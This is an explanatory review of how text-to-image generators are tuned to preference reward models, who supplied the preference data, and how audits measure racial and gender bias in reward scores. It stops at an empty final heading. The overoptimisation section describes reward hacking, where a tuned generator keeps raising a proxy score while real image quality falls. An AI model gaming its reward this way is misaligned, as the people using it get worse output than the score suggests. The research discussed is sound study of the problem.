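# Multilingual and culturally specific prompts as tests of reward-tuned image generators

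## How image generators are tuned to preference scores, and when a prompt is out of distribution

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it to earn higher scores from a reward model, a separate model that rates each image and its prompt with a single number meant to predict which pictures people prefer. The method can work well. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tuned a recent generator, FLUX.2-dev, to a preference score combined with several automatic checks. The tuned model gained 69 points on a public leaderboard where users vote blind between two pictures.

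Preference scores are based on particular people's choices about particular prompts. When a prompt concerns a culture or uses a language that is rare in the preference data, the score may not reflect what people want. Tuning an image generator to that score may then make its depictions more stereotyped or more alike.

### From noise and text to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. They are trained by blending a real picture with random noise in a known proportion and adjusting the network until it can estimate the noise from the blend and the caption. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, write the blend as x(t) = α(t)·x(0) + σ(t)·ε, where x(0) is the picture, ε is the noise, and the share of noise grows with t. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise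 given the prompt, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean picture remains. This usually happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

The picture depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, so a hundred draws of noise give a hundred pictures for one prompt. The prompt "a family having breakfast" names no place, but every picture must show a table, food and faces, and the generator fills these in with whatever its training made likely. Since no single picture can be wrong about the place, it takes the whole set to show whose breakfast the generator produces by default.

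A picture that fits a prompt for a family breakfast can be wrong once the prompt adds "in Vietnam." Besides the prompt's explicit expectations (a family, a breakfast, Vietnam), there are implicit expectations, which are unstated details that people from the culture expect, such as noodle soup on the table.

### Learning a score from pairs

Preference data consist of prompts with two or more images each and a record of which image a person preferred. To turn these records into a score, developers usually start from a network that already relates images to text and train it to output one number, r, for an image and its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use the standard Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one image to the other:

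P(preferred beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a person chose a breakfast picture with a score of 1.2 over one with a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the person had chosen the other picture, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the gradient on each score would be about twice as large.

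The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every picture for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so this training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. If pictures of French breakfasts average 1.6 and pictures of Vietnamese ones average 1.1, the French pictures are not necessarily better.

The record of a choice also leaves out the reason. A person may have chosen a picture for its light, or because the other one showed the wrong food. Su and colleagues argue that this lets reward models score attractiveness and neglect content. The four widely used models they tested agreed with human choices on 57% to 66% of pairs in a standard test set. On a test of object positions, the same four picked the right caption 49% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

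### What a reward is used for

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the generator draws pictures for a list of tuning prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Su and colleagues write the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is the generator before any such tuning. KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output has moved from the base model's, and a larger β keeps the two closer. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so tuning on English prompts about dogs and castles can also change the pictures it draws for a prompt about a Vietnamese breakfast.

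Direct preference optimisation also changes the model's weights and counts as reward tuning, but it needs no separate reward model. Its diffusion version, Diffusion-DPO, trains on pairs of images from the preference data. It makes the denoising steps towards the preferred image more likely, and those towards the rejected image less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the base model. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) notes as a weakness that the stored pairs may not resemble the images the generator produces.

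Noise optimisation leaves the generator's weights fixed. The program generates an image, calculates how small changes in the starting noise would affect the score, adjusts the noise to raise the score, and generates the image again. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how rewards alter the people in an image. Its optimisation results therefore show the direction in which a reward pushes a single image, and are weaker evidence of how a tuned generator usually behaves.

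Choosing the best of N images also leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The generator produces N images, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This method is limited to what the generator produces, so if none of sixteen images shows a plausible Vietnamese table, the selected image won't either.

Filtering training data is harder to classify. Discarding low-scoring images changes no weights in itself, but it affects any generator later trained on the remaining images. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) tests a version of this by fine-tuning a generator on samples that a reward model had selected. Abdel Magid and colleagues list dataset filtering among the common uses of reward models, so preference scores may have influenced a "base" model before anyone tunes it. Comparing base and tuned models would then understate the effect of such scores.

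### Reward overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation means continuing to raise the score after people stop judging the images to be better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = α/(2β).

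Ban and colleagues report the same pattern in image generation. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev against a preference score alone, the score kept climbing while actual quality levelled off and then declined. Researchers without human raters often check instead whether other automatic measures fall as the optimised score rises, as Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. This is weaker evidence, since those measures are imperfect too. The literature also calls this problem "reward hacking", though sometimes with a stricter meaning. *GARDO* (2025) calls a proxy hackable if some generator that maximises it does worse than the base model by the true standard. Overoptimisation starts earlier, when actual quality peaks, and the tuned generator may still be better than the base model at that point.

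Part of the mechanism is simple selection. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the pictures with the highest scores tend to have good quality and also a lucky error. Gao and colleagues show that, with normally distributed quality and error, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variances, a 2-point rise in the score corresponds to a 1-point rise in quality. If the error variance is three times the quality variance, the same rise corresponds to only half a point. So if a reward model makes larger errors on Vietnamese breakfasts than on American ones, quality will improve less on the Vietnamese ones for the same rise in score. Gao and colleagues note that quality never falls under this formula alone. A decline requires something else, such as errors that grow as the images become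 unusual.

The amount of preference data matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality cannot exceed

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the spread of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The term 2pM is roughly the number of compared responses that could answer the prompt. With 200,000 such responses, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 12, but with 200 it stops at about 5. If few comparisons are relevant to a culture, a generator's pictures of that culture should therefore stop improving after less tuning. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues tested their law on text, used a large reward model in place of people, and did not compare cultures.

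### Three ways for a prompt to be out of distribution

A prompt is out of distribution when it is unlike the prompts a model was trained on. A tuned generator depends on several rounds of training, and a prompt can be out of distribution for any of them.

A prompt can be out of distribution for the reward model if the preference data contains few similar prompts or images. *RewardDance* (2025) tested reward models on held-out pairs from their own data and on more than 4,000 pairs from other public sets. Accuracy on the outside pairs better predicted the tuned generator's quality. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the source of the images also matters, because a reward model's scores vary less over images from an unfamiliar source. For images of the same prompt, the standard deviation was 3.53 with a generator that the training data covered and 2.79 with a newer one. The spread also shrank during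 a tuning run, from 1.07 to 0.82. Tuning may have made the images less like those in the reward model's training data, but the images had also grown more alike, which would narrow the scores by itself.

Preference training can weaken abilities the underlying network had. Su and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on preference pairs, and its accuracy on object arrangement, position and counting fell well below its starting level. They did not test cultural knowledge, so it is unclear whether the ability to recognise a dish or a garment also declines.

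Failures may also come from the generator's pretraining. The captioned images may include few Vietnamese kitchens, or their captions may never mention Vietnam. In that case the base model fails even before reward tuning.

Even if the base model draws a convincing breakfast in Hanoi and the reward model scores it fairly, tuning can make the picture worse if none of the tuning prompts resembled that request, because the weights were adjusted to suit other prompts. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* gives a general example, noting that two early reinforcement-learning methods, DPOK and DDPO, do worse on open-vocabulary prompts.

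Suppose a tuned generator produces pancakes and cereal for the prompt "a family having breakfast in Vietnam". If the base model drew pancakes too, pretraining is the likely cause. If the base model drew noodle soup and the reward model scores pancakes higher, the reward is the cause. If the reward model scores noodle soup higher and the tuned generator still draws pancakes, the tuning did not generalize to this prompt. These causes can also combine. A benchmark that rates only the finished generator cannot distinguish between them.

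### Stereotyped and homogenised depictions

A stereotyped depiction shows a group through a narrow, conventional set of attributes that the prompt did not ask for. Homogenisation is a loss of variety across images, either within one culture or between cultures. People often mention the two together, but one can occur without the other.

A set of pictures can vary a great deal and still be stereotyped. A hundred pictures of breakfast in Vietnam might have different faces, rooms, camera angles and light, but all show a family wearing conical hats indoors, with rice terraces filling the window. A set can also have almost no variety even though a rater from Hanoi might accept each picture, as when all hundred show one believable Hanoi flat with the same parents, two children and bowls of phở.

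The usual measures of variety detect only the second problem. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the average visual distance between pairs of images, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) computes diversity over 64 images per prompt. The hundred conical-hat pictures could score well on either measure. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different identities, styles, layouts and tones. This benchmark tests whether a generator can still vary its images on request, not whether it does so when the prompt leaves the choice open.

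A measure that rewards differences between countries can improve as the pictures become more stereotyped. If a generator shows breakfast in Vietnam, Peru and France as the same bright kitchen with the same pancakes, the three sets of pictures will score low. Adding hats, ponchos and berets makes the sets easy to tell apart, which can raise the score.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Studies of culture in image generation commonly use countries in place of cultures for practical reasons. A country name fits into a prompt template and has an accepted translation in most languages. Researchers can use official lists to count and balance the countries they cover. Recruitment platforms record where people live or were born, so a study can match the country in the prompt with cultural raters, who judge images of a culture they know from their own lives.

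Country labels are convenient, but they hide differences within each country. Phở is an ordinary breakfast in Hanoi, while a family in Ho Chi Minh City may well eat broken rice with grilled pork, and one in Huế a different noodle soup. Many families eat at a street stall on the way to work or school, so showing them at a table at home is already an assumption. Vietnam officially recognises 54 ethnic groups, and some of them, such as the Hmong, also live in neighbouring countries. Neither "Vietnam" nor "United States" neatly describes a Vietnamese family in California.

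Averaging ratings by country hides disagreement in the same way. If five raters from Hanoi give a picture 5 out of 5 and five from Ho Chi Minh City give it 1, the national average is 3, though nobody gave it a 3. Averaging may also favour national symbols over everyday details, because people from every region recognise the national costume, while only some recognise what people in a particular town eat for breakfast.

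## Who rated the images and which prompts they saw

The reward models that researchers use most are based on three datasets of human choices: Pick-a-Pic (for PickScore), ImageRewardDB (for ImageReward) and HPDv2 (for HPSv2). None of the published accounts of recruitment gives the raters' nationality, and research groups in China built two of the three datasets. There is therefore little evidence that preference scores reflect the taste of English-speaking people in Western countries.

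Skew can come from the prompts and the images as well as the raters. For example, given the prompt "a family having breakfast in Vietnam", a rater who has never seen such a breakfast may pick the wrong picture. If the dataset has no prompts about Vietnam, even raters who know the country well never get to make that choice. And if both pictures show pancakes, a rater from Hanoi who expects noodle soup cannot choose a picture of it.

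### The raters

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people generated images from their own prompts. They advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The 6,394 users made 968,965 choices, about 150 each on average.

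Kirstain and colleagues do not break these users down by country or language. Few are likely to have lived in mainland China, which blocks all four platforms used for recruitment. Most could probably write an English prompt, but they were not necessarily Western, since the same platforms have large audiences in India and Brazil.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead hired raters through a professional annotation company, and 95.8% of those hired had at least a college-level education. In describing the recruitment, the researchers do not report where the raters lived or which languages they spoke. The researchers themselves worked in Beijing, at the company Zhipu AI and two universities, one of them Tsinghua.

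*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest description of its raters, and presents this openness as an advantage over datasets collected from anonymous internet users. The project employed 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and 7 to check the rankings. A table reports that 32 were women and 25 were men, and that 50 of the 57 were aged between 18 and 35. It also gives their education and whether they worked full time, but not their country or language. The rankers earned 20 yuan an hour and the checkers 25, so they probably worked in mainland China. If so, HPSv2 was trained on rankings by mostly Chinese raters.

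Both hiring processes may also have narrowed the range of taste among the raters. Xu and colleagues tested candidates and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of their candidates, though they also accepted people who scored badly on the test but could explain their choices. Such tests remove careless raters, but they could also remove someone who marks down an attractive picture because the food in it is wrong, if nobody else on the team notices the mistake.

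A large number of comparisons can come from a small number of people. The HPDv2 training set has 645,090 comparisons, drawn from 107,515 groups of four images. One person ranked each group, and each ranking yields six comparisons. An even split among 50 people would be about 12,900 comparisons each. Collecting ten times as many from the same team would give a more precise estimate of that team's taste but no information about anyone else's.

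Pick-a-Pic has an advantage here because its raters wrote the prompts and knew what they had in mind. If somebody in Hanoi asked for a family breakfast, that person chose between the images using their own unstated expectations. The hired raters of the other two sets judged images for prompts written by strangers. Kirstain et al. measured how much this matters by asking friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices. The guesses scored 68.0%, while random guessing would score 56.8% because ties earn half a point. Even for ordinary prompts, outsiders recovered only part of what the prompt's writer wanted.

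| Dataset | Raters | Rater country or language given? | Prompts | Images compared | Guidance to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of a web application | No | Written by the raters | Variants of Stable Diffusion | Pick the preferred image, or a tie |
| ImageRewardDB | Workers hired through an annotation company | No | 8,878 user prompts from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Realism and harmlessness usually outrank a match with the prompt |
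| HPDv2 | 57 contractors paid in yuan | No | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and COCO photo captions | Four generators and real photographs (training set) | Image quality outranks a match with the prompt |

### The prompts

The sample prompts quoted in the three papers are in English, so it is fair to call the prompts English-centred. None of the papers breaks its prompts down by language, so the share in English is unknown. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues state in their main text whether their hired raters read the English prompts or a translation. A rater working from a Chinese translation could be judging a slightly different request from the one the reward model later receives.

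The skew in subject matter is easier to see. ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 both draw on DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts from anonymous Stable Diffusion users. Wu and colleagues found that about 15.0% of DiffusionDB's prompts name Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes, and that 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for digital artists. These users mostly wanted dramatic illustrations, so both datasets are biased toward them.

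To reduce bias in the prompts, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove style words and restate each prompt in one sentence. One original asked for "queen goddess isis" as high fantasy and as a Renaissance oil painting, in the style of two named illustrators. The cleaned version asks for a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis. The rewriting changed the style but not the choice of subject. The example also shows why counting country names in a dataset can mislead, since a prompt can mention Egypt without asking for anything an Egyptian would recognise from daily life. Wu and colleagues note that the rewriting might introduce its own bias, although they found no sign of one.

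About a quarter of the HPDv2 training prompts come from COCO Captions, a set of descriptions of everyday photographs. The captions describe things like kitchens, skateboards and birthday cakes, but seldom appear to specify where the scene is. Kirstain and colleagues print ten COCO captions beside ten Pick-a-Pic prompts to show how the two differ, and none of the twenty names a country.

Xu and colleagues sorted their 8,878 prompts by topic. People account for 3,360, the arts for 2,407, outdoor scenes for 1,189, artifacts for 831 and animals for 413. The remaining 678, under 8%, cover seven other categories, including food, indoor scenes and world knowledge. A dataset with at most a few hundred prompts about food is unlikely to contain many about breakfast in any one country, though prompts about people can also concern a particular culture.

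Repetition narrows the effective range of prompts further. According to Wu and colleagues, 34.9% of the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic come from prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these are only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they compensated by giving each comparison less weight the more often its prompt occurred, but others who use the data may not do this. Pick-a-Pic is still in use, and *FestDPO* (2026) lists the dataset's second version at 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

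Letting anonymous users write the prompts also brought sexual content into the dataset. Kirstain and colleagues filtered it with a list of banned phrases but acknowledged that some remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite a later audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

### The images on offer

Every Pick-a-Pic image came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL or Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ImageRewardDB images came with the DiffusionDB prompts, so they were also made with Stable Diffusion models. If these generators rarely drew a plausible Vietnamese kitchen, raters had few chances to prefer one.

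Wu and colleagues widened the choice by taking training images from two versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and CogView2, and by adding the original photographs for the COCO captions. A photograph can contain details that no generator would have produced, so raters more often have a correct option when one is included. But only about 28,000 of the roughly 434,000 images are photographs.

*HPSv3* (2025) extends the HPDv2 dataset into HPDv3. The new dataset keeps HPDv2's 103,700 prompts and adds images from later generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 and two systems by Chinese companies, Hunyuan and Kolors. It also adds prompts and images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, along with choices that Midjourney users made on Discord. These additions increase the variety of images more than the variety of prompts, because the old prompts remain and the new ones come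 from another community of image-generation enthusiasts.

HPDv3 also adds 57,759 photographs. An automatic predictor scored candidates for aesthetic quality, and only the top 10% in each subject category were included. Selecting within categories keeps landscapes from crowding out pictures of products, but the predictor could still favour, within "food", a styled studio plate over a bowl of phở on a plastic table. Any bias in the predictor would shape the dataset before raters saw it.

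### The instructions

Pick-a-Pic users simply chose the image they preferred. The hired raters followed written rules, and some of those rules bear directly on cultural detail.

Wu and colleagues asked raters to weigh "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and gave image quality priority over matching the prompt. Xu and colleagues likewise told raters that fidelity, meaning realistic and well-formed objects, usually counts for more than alignment with the text. If a prompt asks for a Vietnamese breakfast, and one picture shows a well-rendered plate of pancakes while the other shows a bowl of noodle soup with a mangled hand holding the spoon, a rater who follows either set of rules should prefer the pancakes. This is a reasonable way to train a generator not to mangle hands, but it may partly explain Su and colleagues' finding that reward models neglect content.

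Xu and colleagues instruct raters to mark images of people eating noodles with their hands as incorrect. Their guide lists this as an example of poor fidelity, alongside a Spider-Man with too many legs and a unicorn with several horns. Presumably they wanted to catch a common drawing error. But many people in South India and Sri Lanka eat string hoppers, a dish of steamed rice noodles, by hand, so a rater from Colombo who followed the guide would have to mark down an accurate picture.

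The same guide did ask raters to flag images that denigrate particular groups, and Xu and colleagues report that the raters flagged none for violating protected groups. This may mean that the images contained no open insults, but it is poor evidence that they contained no stereotypes. A picture of a family wearing conical hats at breakfast, for example, stereotypes a group without obviously denigrating anyone.

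### An audit of whom the raters chose

Since little is known about the raters, one can look instead at the people in the images they preferred. Cai, Qiu and colleagues did this for HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), as part of a study of video generators. They used a language model to extract gender, ethnicity and activity from the captions, and three vision-language models to classify the people in the images. They kept only comparisons that involved one of 42 verbs, such as "bake", "fish" or "pray". This left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2, under 4% of the set, and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

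The gender comparison used only pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, so the results don't depend on whether men or women appear more often in each dataset overall. In HPDv2, raters favoured men for 18 of the 26 verbs that had such pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women for 11 of 18 verbs.

These counts are weak evidence. If a coin toss decided each verb, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting verbs also ignores how large each preference was and how many pairs it was based on. In HPDv2 the two images usually came from different generators, so raters could have preferred images of men because the better generator drew men more often. The lean towards men in HPDv2 is more credible than the lean towards women in Pick-a-Pic, partly because the reward model trained on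 HPDv2 also scores men higher.

The ethnicity figures have a more basic problem. Cai and colleagues report that White people account for 43.34% of ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic. Indian people account for 20.20% and 13.34%, Southeast Asian people for only 1.39% and 0.20%. They read this as a strong preference for White people and suggest that the raters may favour a Western-centred look. But they describe no adjustment for how often each group appeared, and the table in their appendix presents the figures as an "ethnicity distribution". A preference would show up in a different quantity:

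selection rate = times chosen / times shown

A group can make up the largest share of preferred images even if raters slightly disfavour it. For example, 1,000 pairs of images, with one person in each image, might show 900 White people and 400 Indian people. If raters chose 433 of the White people and 202 of the Indian people, White people would make up 43.3% of the preferred images and Indian people 20.2%, as in HPDv2. But raters would have chosen White people 48% of the times they appeared, and Indian people 50.5%.

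These numbers are invented, but White people very probably did appear more often. In the same study, Cai and colleagues gave an untuned video generator, ModelScope, prompts that said only "a person", and about 91% of the videos showed someone they classified as White. ModelScope is not one of the generators behind the preference data, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The prompts also matter, because when one asks for an Indian woman, both pictures are likely to show one, and raters' choices between them can't be used to measure a preference for one ethnicity.

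Cai and colleagues could test for an ethnic preference as they did for gender, by keeping only pairs that show different groups for a prompt that names neither. The result would depend on how well software can classify ethnicity. On 400 generated videos, their three models together correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender but only 0.73 for ethnicity. The test would also cover only faces, and a reward model that scores faces from all ethnic groups equally could still score pancakes above phở.

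Some ethnic groups hardly appear among the preferred images. Southeast Asian people make up 0.20% of the Pick-a-Pic sample, so the reward model could make large errors on pictures of them even if every rater was impartial.

### Whether preferences differ between countries

Abdel Magid and colleagues consider it inevitable that annotators' cultural preferences affect the scores. That is plausible, but comparing two datasets is not enough to measure the effect, because people disagree about images even within one team. Pairs of HPDv2 raters agreed on 78.1% of test comparisons, while pairs of ImageRewardDB raters agreed on 65.3%. Agreement depends heavily on the images, so this gap doesn't show that the HPDv2 team had more uniform taste. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when Wu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65.2% of the time when the comparison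 was with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A test of national differences therefore has to show the same pairs of images to people in both countries and compare agreement between the countries with agreement within each. Suppose two people in Vietnam agree on 70% of pairs, and so do two people in the United States. If one person from each country also agree on 70%, nationality makes no visible difference. If they agree on only 60%, that is evidence that it does. The choice of pairs matters just as much. Raters in Hanoi and Chicago might agree about images of dragons but disagree about images of breakfast, so a test on DiffusionDB prompts could miss the disagreement that matters here.

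Ten people judged every group of images in HPDv2's test set, which is close to the right design, but the dataset doesn't include their countries, so it can measure only differences between individuals. Pick-a-Pic has anonymised user identifiers, which make a similar analysis possible on a larger scale. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit personalised rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tested each reward on 50 choices held back from training. This kind of method can detect that two users want different things, but it can't link the difference to where they live. Because each user wrote their own prompts, it is also hard to separate differences in taste from differences in what users asked for.

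## Which people the reward models score higher when the prompt is the same

Researchers can check what a reward model learned from its raters even without knowing where the raters lived. They give it one prompt with several pictures that differ in the race or gender of the person shown, and compare the scores. This is a counterfactual test, because it estimates what a picture would have scored if it had shown someone else. It involves no tuning, so it measures how the reward model scores pictures but not how a tuned generator will behave.

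Two research groups have run such tests on versions of HPS, the reward model trained on HPDv2, and got opposite results for White people. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks them above every other group, while Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scores them lowest of seven groups.

### Matching the pictures

The quantity of interest is the gap between two scores:

gap = r(prompt, picture A) − r(prompt, picture B)

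Both pictures have the same prompt, so their scores can be compared directly. If the prompt doesn't mention race or gender and the pictures are otherwise equally good, their scores should be nearly equal.

Making the pictures equally good is hard because changing a person's race means changing the skin, hair and shape of the face, and the editing software often changes something else as well. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and small parts of the background. They keep the word "counterfactual" but call it imperfect, since nobody can say exactly what the same person would look like with a different race.

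Averaging scores over many pictures removes the effect of random flaws, such as one badly drawn ear, but not of differences that recur with a group. If the image generator draws White faces with fewer flaws, a reward model that only penalises flaws will score pictures of White people higher.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept a written answer identical and changed only the race mentioned in the prompt. Answers written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" prompt also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153. The average of the two differences, about 0.24, is the effect of the prompt alone. Half the gap between them, about 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. The same method does not work for a picture of a person. The picture already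 shows someone's apparent race, so changing the word in the prompt changes whether the picture matches it.

### Faces, jobs and adjectives

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested PickScore, ImageReward and HPS along with two scorers not trained on preference data, CLIP and VQAScore. CLIP, the starting network for PickScore and HPS, measures how closely an image matches a text. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

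The pictures came from three existing collections of computer-generated people. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work or in everyday settings. The prompts were short, such as "A photo of a nurse" or "A photo of a dishonest person". Many of the adjectives came from psychological research on stereotypes.

For each combination of scorer, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

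score = β0 + β1·race + β2·gender + β3·(race × gender) + error

They first rescaled each scorer's results on each collection to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last coefficient, β3, measures how the gap between men and women differs by race. Suppose for "A photo of a nurse" White men average 0, White women 0.5, Black men −0.2 and Black women 0.1. Women then score 0.5 higher than men among White people but 0.3 higher among Black people, so β3 is −0.2.

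The researchers counted a coefficient as systematic if its p-value was below 0.05. One coefficient in twenty would pass by chance, so with this many regressions, patterns across prompts are better evidence than any single result.

The clearest pattern concerned jobs. On average across the scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest race-by-gender effects. These counts would be weaker evidence of a pattern if most of the prompts named occupations to begin with. Women scored higher for jobs such as nurse and receptionist, and men for handyman. The size of the gap correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

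Some of these gaps may reflect reasonable guesses based on job statistics. A CausalFace portrait contains no uniform or hospital ward, so a scorer judging whether it shows a nurse has little to go on except the face. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where the setting gives more information. But job statistics don't explain why the scorers still scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not happen for jobs held mostly by men. Even an accurate guess about who usually does a job is a bad measure of picture quality, because the share of nurses who are women has no bearing on how good a photograph of a male nurse is.

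To compare races, the researchers ranked the pictures in each matched set by score, with 1 as the highest, and averaged the ranks for each group. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, and ranked White men above White women. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. Differences between races were smaller for PickScore, VQAScore and CLIP than for HPS and ImageReward.

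Negative prompts help separate two kinds of bias. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, which looks like a stereotype because the score depends on which group the scorer associates with the word. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for words like "dishonest", so they seem to score White faces higher regardless of the prompt.

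Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret that bonus as a built-in preference about identity. The same pattern would appear if the White faces were better drawn, because drawing quality doesn't depend on the prompt either. The effect is weaker in PickScore, which was also trained on people's choices between attractive and flawed pictures. That is some evidence against the drawing-quality explanation, but PickScore may be less sensitive to the particular flaws involved.

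### Seven groups and 42 activities

Cai and colleagues generated their own pictures with FLUX, using prompts that each placed one of the 42 activities from their dataset audit in a setting, such as baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. They generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity and ethnic group, and 100 more for each gender within it. The reward model scored the pictures against a version of the prompt that left out the attribute under test. For the ethnicity test, it scored a picture made from "An East Asian person is baking" against "A person is baking".

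The study uses three measures, which it also applies to generated videos. For videos, the gender score is

(men − women) / (men + women)

so a score of 0.5 means three men for every woman. A reward model doesn't produce people to count, so for reward models the researchers standardised the scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's. The result is in standard deviations and can exceed 1. A gender score for a reward model therefore can't be compared directly with one for a set of videos.

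The second measure, the representation deviation score, is a group's share minus an equal share, which is 1/7, or 0.143, for seven groups. For videos, the share is the fraction that show the group. For reward models, the researchers converted average standardised scores, z, into shares with the softmax function:

share of group e = exp(z of e) / sum of exp(z) over all seven groups

Simpson's diversity index is 1 minus the sum of the groups' squared shares. For videos, it is the probability that two picked at random show different groups. It is 0 if every video shows the same group and 6/7, or 0.857, if all seven groups have equal shares.

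| Model | Gender score (positive favours men) | White people against an equal share | Highest-scoring group | Lowest-scoring group | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | +0.018 | White (+0.018) | Indian (−0.030) | 0.8495 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | −0.042 | Middle Eastern (+0.032) | White (−0.042) | 0.8492 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.019 | Latino (+0.038) | Black (−0.032) | 0.8470 |
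| PickScore | −0.12 | +0.007 | East Asian (+0.032) | Indian (−0.039) | 0.8483 |

HPSv2.0 scored men higher than women in all seven ethnic groups, by between 0.48 and 0.73 standard deviations. Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 and PickScore as favouring women, but neither model's average gender gap differs significantly from CLIP's. The gap also varies between ethnic groups. PickScore, for example, favoured women by 0.35 among Latino people and men by 0.15 among Indian people.

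HPSv2.0 scored White people significantly lower than CLIP did. This supports the doubt about the same study's dataset audit, which found that White people made up 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2. If that figure had reflected a strong preference for White people, HPSv2.0, which was trained on those choices, should have scored them higher.

The small drops in Simpson's index are not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.67 for HPSv2.0, 0.10 for HPSv2.1 and 0.38 for PickScore. The researchers who ran these tests still interpret the drops as a loss of ethnic diversity.

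Softmax makes substantial gaps look small, so values this close to 0.857 don't show that the reward models treat the groups almost equally. If one group scored a standard deviation above six tied groups, its share would be only 31%, and the index would still be 0.824. The White share of about 10% under HPSv2.0 implies that White people scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations below the other groups.

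Averaging over activities hides more of the variation. Because the seven deviations add up to zero, the index equals 6/7 (0.857) minus the sum of their squares. The average deviations for HPSv2.0 give an index of 0.854, but the published index, which averages the results for single activities, is 0.849. More than half of the published index's shortfall from 0.857 therefore comes from preferences that change with the activity and cancel out in the average.

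### Why the two tests disagree

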